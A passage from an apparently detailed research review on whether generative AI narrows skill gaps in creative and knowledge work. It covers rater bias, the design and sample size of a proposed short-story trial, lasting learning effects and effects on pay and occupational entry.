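Raters can also mistake unaided work for AI-assisted work. If they took polished prose as a sign of AI and 60 per cent of them suspected the skilled writers who had worked alone, those writers would score 5.4. The measured gap without AI would then be 1.7 points, and AI would seem to have narrowed it by only 0.2 points.

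Bohren and colleagues found a penalty of 0.11 points, much smaller than one point. At that size, suspicion would reduce the measured narrowing in the table by about 0.06 points, a difference few studies could detect. Telling raters about AI also made no significant difference to average scores in their study. The bias is a more serious worry when raters strongly object to AI, as many professional illustrators do.

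Researchers can easily check for this suspicion by asking raters to guess which works involved AI once they have finished all their scoring, so that the question doesn't create the suspicion. If raters suspect AI equally often in works by skilled and less skilled people, both with and without AI, suspicion is unlikely to have distorted the skill gap. If they don't, a separate group of raters could score the same works with randomly assigned labels saying whether AI was used. The difference in scores between the two labels would show the size of the penalty for each group. The researchers would have to tell these raters afterwards that some of the labels were false.

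### What raters miss when they see only a few works

Like Doshi and Hauser's readers, Bohren and colleagues' raters had little chance to notice repetition. Only 224 of the 1,690 texts came from GPT-4, so someone who read 20 would typically have seen two or three of them, split between two questions. To measure repetition, the researchers used software to group texts with similar meanings. At the stricter of their two settings, the 100 highest-rated texts by people without AI contained 52 distinct ideas, and GPT-4's 100 highest-rated contained 36. Across all the texts, the proportion of distinct ideas was about the same, at 30 per cent for people and 28 per cent for GPT-4. But that comparison favours GPT-4, because people had written three times as many texts, and ideas are more likely to be repeated in a larger set.

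Five research assistants, who were art and business students, read all the texts. They rated GPT-4 only 0.55 points above people without AI, compared with 1.88 points among the public. They also rated Bard, whose answers were the most repetitive, more harshly than the public did. They rated people with AI only 0.14 points above people without it, a difference that is described as insignificant in the paper's text but marked as significant at the 5 per cent level in its regression table. The assistants may have been less impressed by GPT-4 because they had seen its ideas many times, but their training or tiredness could also explain the difference.

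A better test would randomly vary what raters read beforehand. Everyone scores the same story, but some first read five stories people wrote without AI, and others first read five stories people wrote with AI. The made-up scores below show how this might change the ratings of two AI-assisted stories.

| | After five unaided stories | After five AI-assisted stories |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled writer, with AI | 6.0 | 5.0 |
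| Skilled writer, with AI | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The less skilled writer stayed close to the AI's plot, so their story's score drops by a full point once readers have seen similar plots. The skilled writer changed more of the plot, so their score drops much less. A study that mixed a few AI-assisted stories with many unaided ones would find a gap of 0.5 points between the two writers, but the gap would be 1.3 points among readers who mostly see AI-assisted work. Some raters should also score unaided stories after reading the same two sets, because reading five good stories in a row might make any story look worse, even one with an unfamiliar plot.

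Researchers could also have the public judge whole collections. Each rater would read ten stories from one group and ten from another, then say which collection they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can score collections as it does single stories. Comparing those scores with the average ratings of the individual stories would show how much readers mind repetition within a collection.

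## Designing an experiment that can answer the question

None of the creative experiments described so far combines a wide range of skill, a separate baseline, a control group and enough people to measure a change in the skill gap. A trial of short-story writing could combine all four. Each participant would write two stories of about 500 words, the first without AI and the second in a randomly assigned condition. Ordinary readers would score both without knowing who had used AI.

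### The writers and their first stories

The trial needs beginners, keen amateurs and published writers, because it can only measure gaps between people who take part. Each participant writes one story on each of two topics, in random order, so that the effect of an easier topic isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. Before anyone gets access to AI, participants also report their training and take a short reasoning test.

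Readers then rate the first stories, which may take a few days. The researchers rank the writers by these ratings, divide them into, say, ten skill levels, and randomise within each level. If a level contains 40 writers, ten go to each of four conditions. Randomising all the writers at once would also balance the conditions on average, but in any one trial it might put too many of the best professionals in the same condition.

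Randomising after the first story also reduces the bias that dropouts can cause, because people who quit during that story have not yet been assigned to a condition. If weak writers gave up more often without AI than with it, the writers left in the group without AI would be unusually good, and the skill gap in that group would look too small. In Cruces and colleagues' business experiment with GPT-4.1, only 1,174 of the 1,795 people randomised finished. The shares who finished with AI (64 per cent) and without it (66 per cent) were similar, so the dropouts probably caused little bias.

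A small pilot should show whether the task is hard enough. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task until less educated people found it challenging but could finish it without AI. Even with AI, only about 13 per cent of the less educated group and 21 per cent of the more educated group scored 9.75 or more out of 10, so the maximum score did little to obscure differences in performance.

### Four conditions

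| Condition | What the AI does | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Everything |
| Ideas only | Suggests plots and characters in brief notes | Picks or rejects ideas and writes every sentence |
| Execution only | Drafts and edits from the writer's outline | Works out the plot before getting access |
| Free use | Whatever the writer asks | Decides what to delegate |

Comparing each AI condition with no AI shows which kind of help changes the gap. If the gap were 30 points without AI, 27 with ideas only, 18 with execution only and 20 with free use, help with execution would narrow it by 12 points and help with ideas by 3. These two effects may not add up to the effect of free use, because a good draft improves a story more when the plot is good, and because people who are free to use AI however they like may not use it much.

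To keep the two kinds of help apart, writers in the execution condition should first submit a detailed outline, because an AI that drafts a story from a two-line outline has to invent most of the plot. The researchers can then check a sample of stories for major events that weren't in the outline. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, used a similar sequence in a short-story trial with GPT-5 mini. Everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story without AI, and a random half then got an assistant for the writing. That assistant could still change the plot, so its help was not limited to execution.

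All three AI conditions should use the same model version throughout. If the provider updated the model halfway through, early and late participants would receive different treatments.

### What the AI can do alone

Suppose less skilled writers score 40 without AI and 60 with free use of it, while skilled writers score 70 either way. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 10, but this could have happened in very different ways. To help tell them apart, researchers can add an AI-only benchmark, in which the AI writes stories from the task instructions alone and readers rate them among the human-written ones.

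| Average score of the AI alone | What the scores of 60 and 70 suggest |
|---|---|
| 45 | Less skilled writers and the AI do better together than either does alone |
| 60 | Less skilled writers may be submitting the AI's stories, while skilled writers add something |
| 75 | Both groups would do better to submit the AI's story unchanged |

If both groups instead scored 60, the same as the AI alone, the gap might have closed because the AI replaced everyone's contribution and nobody's skill affected the result any more. Equal averages can't prove this, since people might rewrite the AI's stories completely without making them better or worse. The researchers should therefore also check how much of the AI's text each writer kept, and whether the rating of a writer's first story still predicts the rating of their second.

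Jo and Raghavan measured the second of these by breaking each final text into short runs of consecutive words and counting the runs that had appeared in the AI's replies but not in the writer's own request. In a second trial, 400 people wrote product pitches for a digital camera, and half of them had the assistant. The AI supplied between two thirds and nine tenths of the text in the typical assisted pitch, depending on what the researchers had promised to reward.

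The benchmark also depends on the prompt, which may be why GPT-4 alone outscored people using GPT-4 in Bohren and colleagues' study. A fair test therefore needs at least two benchmarks, one produced by pasting in the participants' instructions unchanged and one produced with a prompt written by an experienced user. Bohren and colleagues also asked for four alternative answers in each chat, so their 224 GPT-4 texts came from about 56 conversations and were not fully independent. Asking for one story in each of 200 new chats would avoid this.

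A more demanding benchmark would let the AI revise its work. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing*, AI agents planned a story, wrote it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. Readers found these stories more creative than stories people produced through the same steps, but the AI's stories were less varied. When a person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories were about as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. When people revised the stories, variety also rose but creativity fell. There were only 24 all-AI story chains and 24 with human planning, so a modest loss of creativity from human planning could have gone unnoticed. The result is still a reason to compare both variety and ratings with the benchmark, because people may add variety that ratings of single stories don't capture.

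### How many writers the trial needs

The calculation is simplest with two conditions (no AI and free use) and two skill groups of equal size. Let N be the total number of writers, and let scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.

The average effect of AI is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from trial to trial, is

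√(1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)) = 2/√N

The interaction effect combines four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large:

√(4 × 1/(N/4)) = 4/√N

A trial has 80 per cent power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5 per cent test, this requires an effect of 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 further out for 80 per cent of estimates to pass that point. The two sample sizes follow:

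- For an average effect of 0.5, 2.8 × 2/√N = 0.5, so N = (5.6/0.5)², or about 125.
- For an interaction effect of 0.25 in either direction, 2.8 × 4/√N = 0.25, so N = (11.2/0.25)², or about 2,000.

The second trial has to be 16 times as large because halving the effect multiplies the required number of people by four, and doubling the standard error multiplies it by four again. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives this derivation and notes that the 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes. An average effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.25 mean that AI improves less skilled writers' stories by 0.625 and skilled writers' by 0.375. If the improvements were 1 and 0 instead, the interaction would be −1, and 125 people would be enough to detect it. For this reason, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives separate sample size recommendations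 for 12 types of interaction.

A trial with 125 people would have only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.25. It would also exaggerate any interaction it detected, because only unusually large estimates would be statistically significant. The simulation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives an average of about 0.86 for such estimates, more than three times the true effect.

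Noisy ratings raise the number further. If the standard deviation of 1 refers to the true quality of the stories and the average ratings have a reliability of 0.71, the variance of those ratings is 1/0.71, or 1.41. The required sample grows in proportion, from 2,000 to about 2,800. That reliability corresponds to ten readers per story when a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. With more readers, the trial would need fewer writers:

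| Readers per story | Reliability | Writers needed | Ratings of second stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 2,300 | 68,000 |

A writer costs much more than a rating, so using only four readers per story to save on ratings would raise the total cost. Going from ten readers per story to thirty reduces the number of writers needed by about 500 but requires 40,000 more ratings.

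Most published experiments are far too small to detect an interaction of 0.25. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), for example, 486 people developed ideas with one of four versions of a language model or without any, so each condition had about 97 people. The table applies the same calculation to this experiment and several others, allowing for conditions of unequal size. It treats each experiment as a comparison of two equally sized skill groups and gives interactions in standard deviations of the observed scores. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is less sensitive than its total of 219 artists suggests, because only 51 of them worked without AI.

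| Experiment | People in the two conditions | Smallest gap change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, illustrations | 219 (168 and 51) | 0.90 |
| Doshi and Hauser, no AI or up to five ideas | 193 | 0.81 |
| *Partnering with Generative AI*, any two conditions | about 194 | 0.80 |
| Atzori and colleagues, imaginative texts | 360 | 0.60 |
| Noy and Zhang, business writing | 453 | 0.53 |
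| Cruces and colleagues, business problem | 1,174 | 0.33 |

Even the largest of the four creative experiments could reliably detect only a change of more than half the skill gap, if the gap without AI were one standard deviation. Atzori and colleagues chose their sample size to match similar experiments, a practice that can keep trials small. Cruces and colleagues, who set out to measure a gap, found a change of 0.41, well above the smallest change their trial could detect.

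A trial needs fewer people if the analysis treats skill as a score instead of splitting writers into halves. If skill follows a bell curve and the effect of AI changes with it in a straight line, the trial needs about 64 per cent as many people, or 1,800 instead of 2,800. But this advantage is easily lost if the first story is a poor measure of skill, so it would be unwise to cut the sample in advance.

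With 1,400 people each in the no-AI and free-use conditions and 700 in each of the two partial-help conditions, the trial would need 4,200 writers. It could then detect a gap change of 0.25 from free use and about 0.31 from either kind of partial help. Rating all 8,400 stories ten times would take 84,000 ratings. Bohren and colleagues collected almost 64,000 ratings of shorter texts, so the trial would be expensive but feasible.

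### The main equation

Every rating gets its own line in the data. For writer i and reader j, the regression is

scoreᵢⱼ = a + b × AIᵢ + c × skilledᵢ + d × (AIᵢ × skilledᵢ) + f × firstᵢ + readerⱼ + storyᵢ + chanceᵢⱼ

As before, d is the change in the skill gap. The new terms are the average rating of the writer's first story (first), the reader's generosity (reader) and how much better or worse this story is than the rest of the equation predicts (story).

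The last two terms matter because ratings of the same story, or by the same reader, are not independent. The analysis must therefore cluster standard errors by both story and reader, which allows ratings that share either one to be correlated. Bohren and colleagues gave each reader a separate term and clustered by text. If each writer produced several stories with AI, the analysis would have to cluster by writer instead of by story.

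Researchers should adjust only for things they measured before anyone used AI. Atzori and colleagues adjusted for the length of the final text, which AI itself can change. Access to their assistant raised the average rating by 0.41 points, but the estimate fell to 0.30 after they adjusted for length, gender and the ten-word test. If AI helps people partly by letting them write more, adjusting for length removes some of the effect that the trial is meant to measure.

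Dropping people who rushed can cause the same problem. In the study by Bohren and colleagues, people with AI finished sooner on average, so a minimum completion time would remove different kinds of people from the two conditions. Any such rule should depend on behaviour during the first story, when nobody has AI.

### When people ignore the AI, or use it anyway

The main analysis compares writers by the condition they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI. It therefore measures the effect of access, which can change the gap even if AI helps all its users equally. Suppose using AI adds 10 points to any writer's story score, but 90 per cent of less skilled writers use it and only 50 per cent of skilled writers do. Access then adds 9 points on average for less skilled writers and 5 for skilled writers, so the gap narrows by 4.

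Atzori and colleagues report that the 23 per cent of students who had access to the assistant but never used it scored about the same as students without access. They conclude that the whole benefit comes from active use. This is plausible, but the students chose whether to use the assistant.

A safer way to estimate the effect of use is to divide the effect of access by the difference in use between the two conditions. In the Argentine experiment, 84 per cent of people with access used the assistant, while the researchers suspected 13 per cent of the control group of using outside AI. Within each education group, use differed by about 70 percentage points. Dividing the two groups' gains from access (1.24 and 0.83 standard deviations) by these differences gives gains from use of about 1.77 and 1.17. Use would then narrow the gap by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for access.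 This assumes that access affects scores only through use and that the researchers' suspicions were correct.

Imperfect take-up also makes the trial less sensitive. If AI use differs between the treatment and control groups by 71 percentage points at both skill levels, a gap change of 0.25 among users appears as only 0.18, and detecting it takes about twice as many people. Keeping the control group away from AI therefore helps. Jo and Raghavan made participants work in full-screen mode, blocked pasting from other windows and saved the text every five seconds to look for suspiciously fluent writing. For the product pitches, their checks removed 18 people without the assistant and 17 with it, so the removals don't seem to have unbalanced the conditions much.

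Participants' beliefs about the judging matter too. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) report that workers who knew AI would judge their output were more likely to use outside tools, including language models, than workers who expected human judges. Researchers who use public judging can truthfully tell writers that people will read their stories.

### Showing that nothing changed

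A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect on the gap. Before the trial, the researchers should publish the smallest change in the gap they would consider important. If they choose 0.25 standard deviations and the gap without AI turns out to be 1 standard deviation, that change would be a quarter of the gap.

They can then run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out changes of that size in both directions. The data do so if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the interaction lies entirely between −0.25 and 0.25. (It is 90 per cent because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level.) An interval from −0.10 to 0.14 would justify saying that AI made no important difference to the gap. An interval from −0.45 to 0.20 would be inconclusive, even though it also includes zero. If the interval ran from −0.20 to −0.05,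 AI would have narrowed the gap, but by too little to matter.

In the Argentine experiment, the gap of 0.139 standard deviations that remained with AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). But the p-value implies a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.28, which extends beyond an equivalence margin of 0.25, so the result would not show that the gap had closed. Cruces and colleagues rightly describe the convergence as incomplete.

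An equivalence test needs slightly more people than a test for a change. If AI had no effect on the gap, the trial would need about 2,200 writers to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this with perfectly reliable ratings, or about 3,100 with a reliability of 0.71. With 2,800 writers and a reliability of 0.71, the chance is about 75 per cent.

### Paying for good work

People paid a flat fee have little reason to improve on the AI's first draft, so a trial that doesn't reward quality may make everyone's work look alike. A professional writer with a reputation to protect would probably try harder. But it isn't obvious which work the trial should reward.

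In two trials, Jo and Raghavan promised people bonuses for either originality or technical quality. Among people who wrote product pitches with AI, those promised a bonus for originality produced significantly more varied texts on six of seven measures of meaning and style. They also kept less of the AI's wording. In the smaller short-story trial, with 200 people, most differences were in the same direction but not significant. An AI judge, GPT-6-Luna, gave the originality group somewhat lower marks for technical quality.

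These results don't show how incentives affect the skill gap, because the researchers did not measure skill beforehand or ask the public to judge the work. The two rewards also differed in how people could win them. People in the originality group competed for a limited number of prizes, while the bonus for technical quality was open to everyone who met a fixed standard. Competition may therefore explain some of the difference. In the end everyone received the same bonus, which meant the researchers did not have to judge originality but might make future participants doubt such promises.

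Atzori and colleagues randomly assigned three payment schemes and found that they made little difference. AI raised average ratings by 0.67 points when the best of four writers won a prize, by 0.32 when pay rose with the rating and by 0.16 when a lottery decided who got paid, but the difference between the tournament and the lottery could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Maeda, Markoulakis and Zissimos (2024) registered a similar trial, *Incentives for Creative Production*, with a planned 360 people. The registration contains no results. Everyone would write one text without AI and then another with it, under a flat fee, performance pay or a tournament. No group would write both texts without AI, so the design could compare payment schemes but not isolate the effect of AI on the skill gap.

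In the short-story trial, the researchers could pay everyone a fee and give a bonus to the writers whose stories readers rate in the top quarter for their skill level and condition. If all writers competed for the same bonuses, beginners without AI might see no chance of winning and stop trying, which would widen the gap in the control group. Cruces and colleagues similarly ranked people for payment only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI.

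### Two registered trials

Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2025) registered a trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Creativity*, in which people have five minutes to assemble a form from matchsticks. A panel judges photographs of the results for originality and elaboration, and the top three in each session win money. People in the AI condition can work without help, choose ready-made prompts or write their own. The registration was last updated in August 2025 and contains no results.

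The analysis plan *Artificial Intelligence and Human Creativity* predicts that AI will help people who rate themselves as uncreative more than people who rate themselves as creative. The trial would directly test whether AI narrows a gap, but the planned sample is only 50 to 70 adults per condition, plus as many children. Even with 140 adults, it could reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change were at least about 0.95 standard deviations. Participants also rate their own creativity after the task, so AI may already have influenced their answers.

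The researchers seem to randomly assign whole sessions, rather than individuals, to the AI or no-AI condition. If one session attracts many art students, they will all be in the same condition, so the analysis should cluster by session. Four other predictions involve groups that people choose for themselves, such as those who decline AI or write their own prompts, so differences between the people could explain the results. However, the researchers did test their first design and replaced it when the task failed to separate good work from bad, and a trial of any size should include such a test.

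The other registration is mainly useful for its choice of task. Sandvik (2024), in *Effect of A.I. Evaluators on Creative Output*, planned to have 1,000 people write short promotions for New York City. The trial varied whether people expected an AI or a human judge, and whether they earned 50 cents for every acceptable promotion or $50 for each one among the ten best. It did not give anyone an AI assistant, so any chatbot use by participants was unwanted. The task made such use easy, because chatbots are trained on plenty of text about New York and can produce ten promotions in seconds.

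A follow-up registered in August 2026 makes it harder to get help from a chatbot. Participants learn about an imaginary holiday resort from a short video and see the audience for each promotion in pictures, so anyone who wants a chatbot's help must first give it this information. The registry lists the original trial as completed and the follow-up, with another 1,000 people, as planned.

A task based on material that is hard to give to a chatbot would help to keep the control group from using AI, but it would also make AI less useful to the people assigned to use it. The Argentine experiment suggests a solution. Cruces and colleagues loaded the business report into their own assistant in advance, so people with access could ask about it immediately. The short-story trial could use a short silent film as the topic and load its contents into the official assistant beforehand. That assistant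 would then be easy to use for the task, while outside chatbots would still be awkward.

### What the results would mean

The table assumes that the smallest change that matters is 0.25 standard deviations. Any conclusion would apply only to the model the writers used, and a stronger model might give a different result.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The gap narrows, less skilled writers improve, and both groups score above the AI alone | AI helps weaker writers most, and people still add to what it can do |
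| The gap almost disappears, both groups match the AI alone and keep most of its text, and first stories no longer predict second ones | AI has largely replaced the writers' own contributions |
| The gap narrows mainly because skilled writers do worse than without AI | AI holds skilled writers back, perhaps by tempting them to accept its drafts |
| The gap narrows with execution only but hardly changes with ideas only | Weaker writers mainly lacked technique |
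| The gap narrows with ideas only but hardly changes with execution only | Weaker writers mainly lacked good plots |
| The gap widens with free use but not with either kind of partial help | Skilled writers are probably better at directing the AI and deciding what to delegate |
| The gap narrows, but readers prefer a collection of stories written without AI | Weaker writers gain individually, but readers lose variety |
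| The 90 per cent interval for the gap change lies between −0.25 and 0.25 | AI does not change the gap by an important amount |
| The interval includes zero and also changes larger than 0.25 | The trial has not settled the question |

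## From a rated task to skills, jobs and pay

A trial could find that AI closes the skill gap in short stories even if beginners become no better at writing and earn no more. Their stories may get worse again as soon as they work without the AI. An editor who can get equally good stories from many more people may also pay less for each one.

### After the AI is taken away

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether management consultants could do the work of data scientists. In spring 2024, 573 people at the Boston Consulting Group started the experiment and 487 finished it. A randomly chosen group learned to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, while the others learned to use Google and programmers' websites such as Stack Overflow. Each person then did two of three 90-minute tasks, all of which GPT-4 would get wrong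 on its own: writing code to analyse data, answering questions about statistical models and predicting football results.

For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the consultants fell short of them. The figures come from *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
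|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

ChatGPT brought the consultants much closer to the data scientists but didn't clearly narrow the gaps among the consultants themselves. Those who could already code gained 51 points on coding, 16 on statistics and 27 on prediction. Comparing these with the average gains suggests that the gap among consultants narrowed on statistics and widened on prediction.

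Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the people who had used it did no better than the rest. They were also worse at guessing which problems GPT-4 could solve. They may still have learned something, because the comparison group had spent just as long practising with websites that explain how code works. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less educated people kept a small part of their gain.

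*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit from practising with AI. The researchers asked 2,238 people to rewrite a bad cover letter, then taught them five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. People then practised on another letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, practised without it, or did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

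People who had practised with AI wrote letters that scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of people who had practised alone. A day later the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations, and people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised. During practice, the AI group had typed only about a quarter as much as the group that practised alone.

The scores measured how well each letter followed the five principles, which favoured people who had just watched a tool apply them. A separate group of raters therefore read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54 per cent of the time and those from people who had practised alone 50 per cent, so the practical benefit seems real but small.

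In a later experiment, people who only read a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so they apparently learned from the example. In the first experiment, the benefit did not detectably depend on how well people wrote beforehand. Practising with AI therefore improved people's unaided writing without clearly changing the gap in unaided skill.

The cover-letter writers had just learned what to look for, could understand the AI's example and then did the same kind of task again. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, so a working program may have taught them little. Their final test also consisted of technical questions instead of another dataset to analyse. They might have done better on a test that resembled their practice.

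A trial with patent lawyers fits the idea that people need some expertise to learn from AI. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026), senior lawyers who used AI for 90 days later showed better judgement without it than seniors who had not used it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored either strongly or weakly. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the trial included 133 lawyers and that juniors gained most while they had the AI. The AI may therefore have narrowed the skill gap between junior and senior lawyers while they used it and widened it afterwards.

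The second half of that claim is uncertain. By the sample-size formula above, a trial of 133 people could reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change were about one standard deviation. Testing the lawyers beforehand would make the trial more sensitive, but the unaided gain among seniors was only 0.45.

### Creative skill without the assistant

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), an early experiment on creative skill, found no lasting benefit. In it, 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT made its users' work more creative for five days, but the advantage disappeared when they worked without it on day 7 and day 30. Their ideas remained more alike than those of students who had never used it.

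Newer experiments suggest that how people use AI matters. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students to improve a product and then to invent one without AI. On the first task, some students worked alone, some used ChatGPT freely, and some had to come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them.

Students with free use of ChatGPT produced the most creative improvements on the first task, but their later inventions were no better than those of students who had worked alone. Students who had to think before using ChatGPT gained nothing on the first task but later produced the most creative inventions. Practice at thinking unaided can't explain this, because the students without ChatGPT had practised too. The students with free use had mostly told ChatGPT to write the solution, while those who thought first had more often asked it to improve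 their own ideas.

*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in essay writing. People who had to adopt the AI's text reasoned worse in a second essay, which they wrote without AI 15 to 20 minutes later. However, the main analysis includes only 659 of the 900 people randomised, so dropouts may have made the groups less comparable.

Handing the whole task to AI also seems to harm simpler skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. People who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In the first experiment, GPT-5 had been given every problem with its solution, and The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine can measurably* notes that people could get the solution by typing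 "Answer?". Getting answers this way is very different practice from studying a rewritten letter.

Other results are less clear. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had learned with AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on essays they wrote without it a week later, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 25 minutes of designing advertisements with AI did not significantly change people's unaided creative thinking. With only 36 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

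People working alone may also improve while those using AI do not. Rice Business describes an experiment in which people did a series of creative tasks alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot users started well ahead but stayed at the same level, while the others improved and caught up by the seventh round. A trial with a single AI-assisted story would have measured only the early lead.

The short-story trial could test whether AI has a lasting effect on the skill gap by having everyone write a third story a week later, without AI. Researchers would then compare the gap among people who had used AI with the gap among people who hadn't.

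### Why equal scores need not mean equal pay

Experiments on skill gaps give everyone the same task, but employers give workers different tasks. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* gives the example of a law firm in which new lawyers draft memos and partners manage clients. An experiment on memo writing might find that AI helps new lawyers most. But if AI can write the memos, the firm may need fewer new lawyers while still needing partners to manage clients.

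The same could happen at an advertising agency where junior copywriters produce product descriptions and a creative director plans the campaigns. A trial that gives the juniors an AI assistant and scores their descriptions can't show whether the agency would decide not to hire juniors. Lichtinger reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But the firms chose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

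Scores also ignore time. Illustrators who finish sooner with AI could earn more per hour even if their pictures are no better.

### More output, more competitors

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, built a model of how AI affects pay in different occupations. Each occupation requires a minimum level of expertise, and only people above that level can enter it. AI changes pay in two ways:

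1. It saves time, so each worker produces more. This tends to raise pay.
2. It lowers the expertise required, so more people can enter. The extra competition tends to reduce pay.

If nothing else in the economy changes, pay in an occupation is proportional to

A^(1 − 1/σ) / L^(1/σ)

where A is output per worker, L is the number of workers and σ measures how easily buyers switch between the products of different occupations. If σ is 2, this simplifies to √(A / L). The made-up table below applies this formula to illustrators, with everything set to 1 before AI.

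| | Output per illustrator | Number of illustrators | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI saves time | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| AI saves time and some people enter | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| AI saves time and many people enter | 1.44 | 1.96 | 0.86 |

In the second row, output rises by 44 per cent but pay rises by 20 per cent, because buyers will take the extra pictures only at a lower price. In the last row, illustrators earn less than before even though each produces more.

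Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated the size of these effects by having GPT-5.2 rate how much expertise people need for 19,265 work tasks, with and without AI. The share of tasks rated four out of five for expertise fell from 30 to 8.4 per cent with AI. In the average occupation, AI could save about 17 per cent of working time and qualify another 11 per cent of the workforce to enter it.

The time savings were largest in occupations that require the most expertise. The number of newly qualified people also rose with the expertise required, but fell steeply in roughly the top tenth of occupations, where few outsiders come close to the required level even with AI. The best-paid occupations therefore gained productivity without much new competition. In the model, easier entry reduced inequality between occupations, but productivity gains increased it more.

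Easier entry also takes time to affect pay. In a version of the model that includes retraining, easier entry eventually reduced inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent, and about 80 per cent of that reduction occurred within nine years.

An occupation's pay can also depend on which of its tasks AI takes over. GPT-5.2 rated similar shares of the tasks of university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers as automatable. For teaching assistants, these included grading and preparing course materials, which require relatively high expertise, so many more people could do the remaining work. For engineers, they were mostly easier tasks such as record keeping, so hardly anyone new could enter the occupation. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found the same pattern with earlier technology, where automation lowered wages and increased employment if it removed expert tasks, but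 raised wages and reduced employment if it removed inexpert ones.

The estimates rely on a language model's assessment of what AI can do, and Hosseini and Lichtinger don't model how quickly people adopt it. Their main model also excludes the possibility that firms replace workers with AI, because inequality could rise or fall depending on which plausible assumptions they make about this. A bigger limitation for creative work is that they assume everyone in an occupation earns the same. The model can therefore help explain why illustrators as a group might earn less, but it can't show whether AI narrows the pay gap between good and bad illustrators.

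### Doing work beyond one's training

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that AI opens occupations to more people. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, studied 673 final-year German IT apprentices. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT Pro accounts, and the others worked without the internet. Each apprentice did one task from the official curriculum and two that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

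ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores on the more advanced tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points. Immediately after each task, the apprentices also answered questions about it without AI, and those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the others. This is more encouraging than the consultants' result, perhaps because the apprentices already knew a lot about computers. But these immediate tests don't measure how much they would remember a month later.

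The comparison group could not look anything up, so the gain was larger than it would be for someone who normally uses a search engine. An engineer's job involves much more than completing a few tasks, and the trial did not test whether employers would hire or pay the apprentices as engineers. The largest gain, 44 points, was on a task within their training, so AI did not make existing knowledge useless.

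*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of what clients will pay for. It examines how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates on the website Upwork predicted demand from clients before and after the release of ChatGPT. In types of work more exposed to AI, profiles became less important and price more important, as we would expect if clients thought AI had made freelancers more interchangeable.

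But freelancers can also use ChatGPT to write their profiles. If all the profiles sound equally impressive, clients may ignore them even though they care about skill as much as before. The study's evidence that clients focus more on price is therefore stronger than its evidence that skill has lost value.

### Artists and stock images

Early US data show little effect on artists' pay. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compared artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models, using employer and household surveys from 2017 to 2024. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall through 2023. Some analyses found slower employment growth in these occupations in 2023, but others did not.

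The comparison would miss a loss that affected all artistic occupations equally. It also uses exposure to language models, although image generators, which have improved greatly since 2023, may be a bigger threat to illustrators. Average earnings can stay the same while income moves from some artists to others, so the results don't show whether AI narrowed the pay gap among artists.

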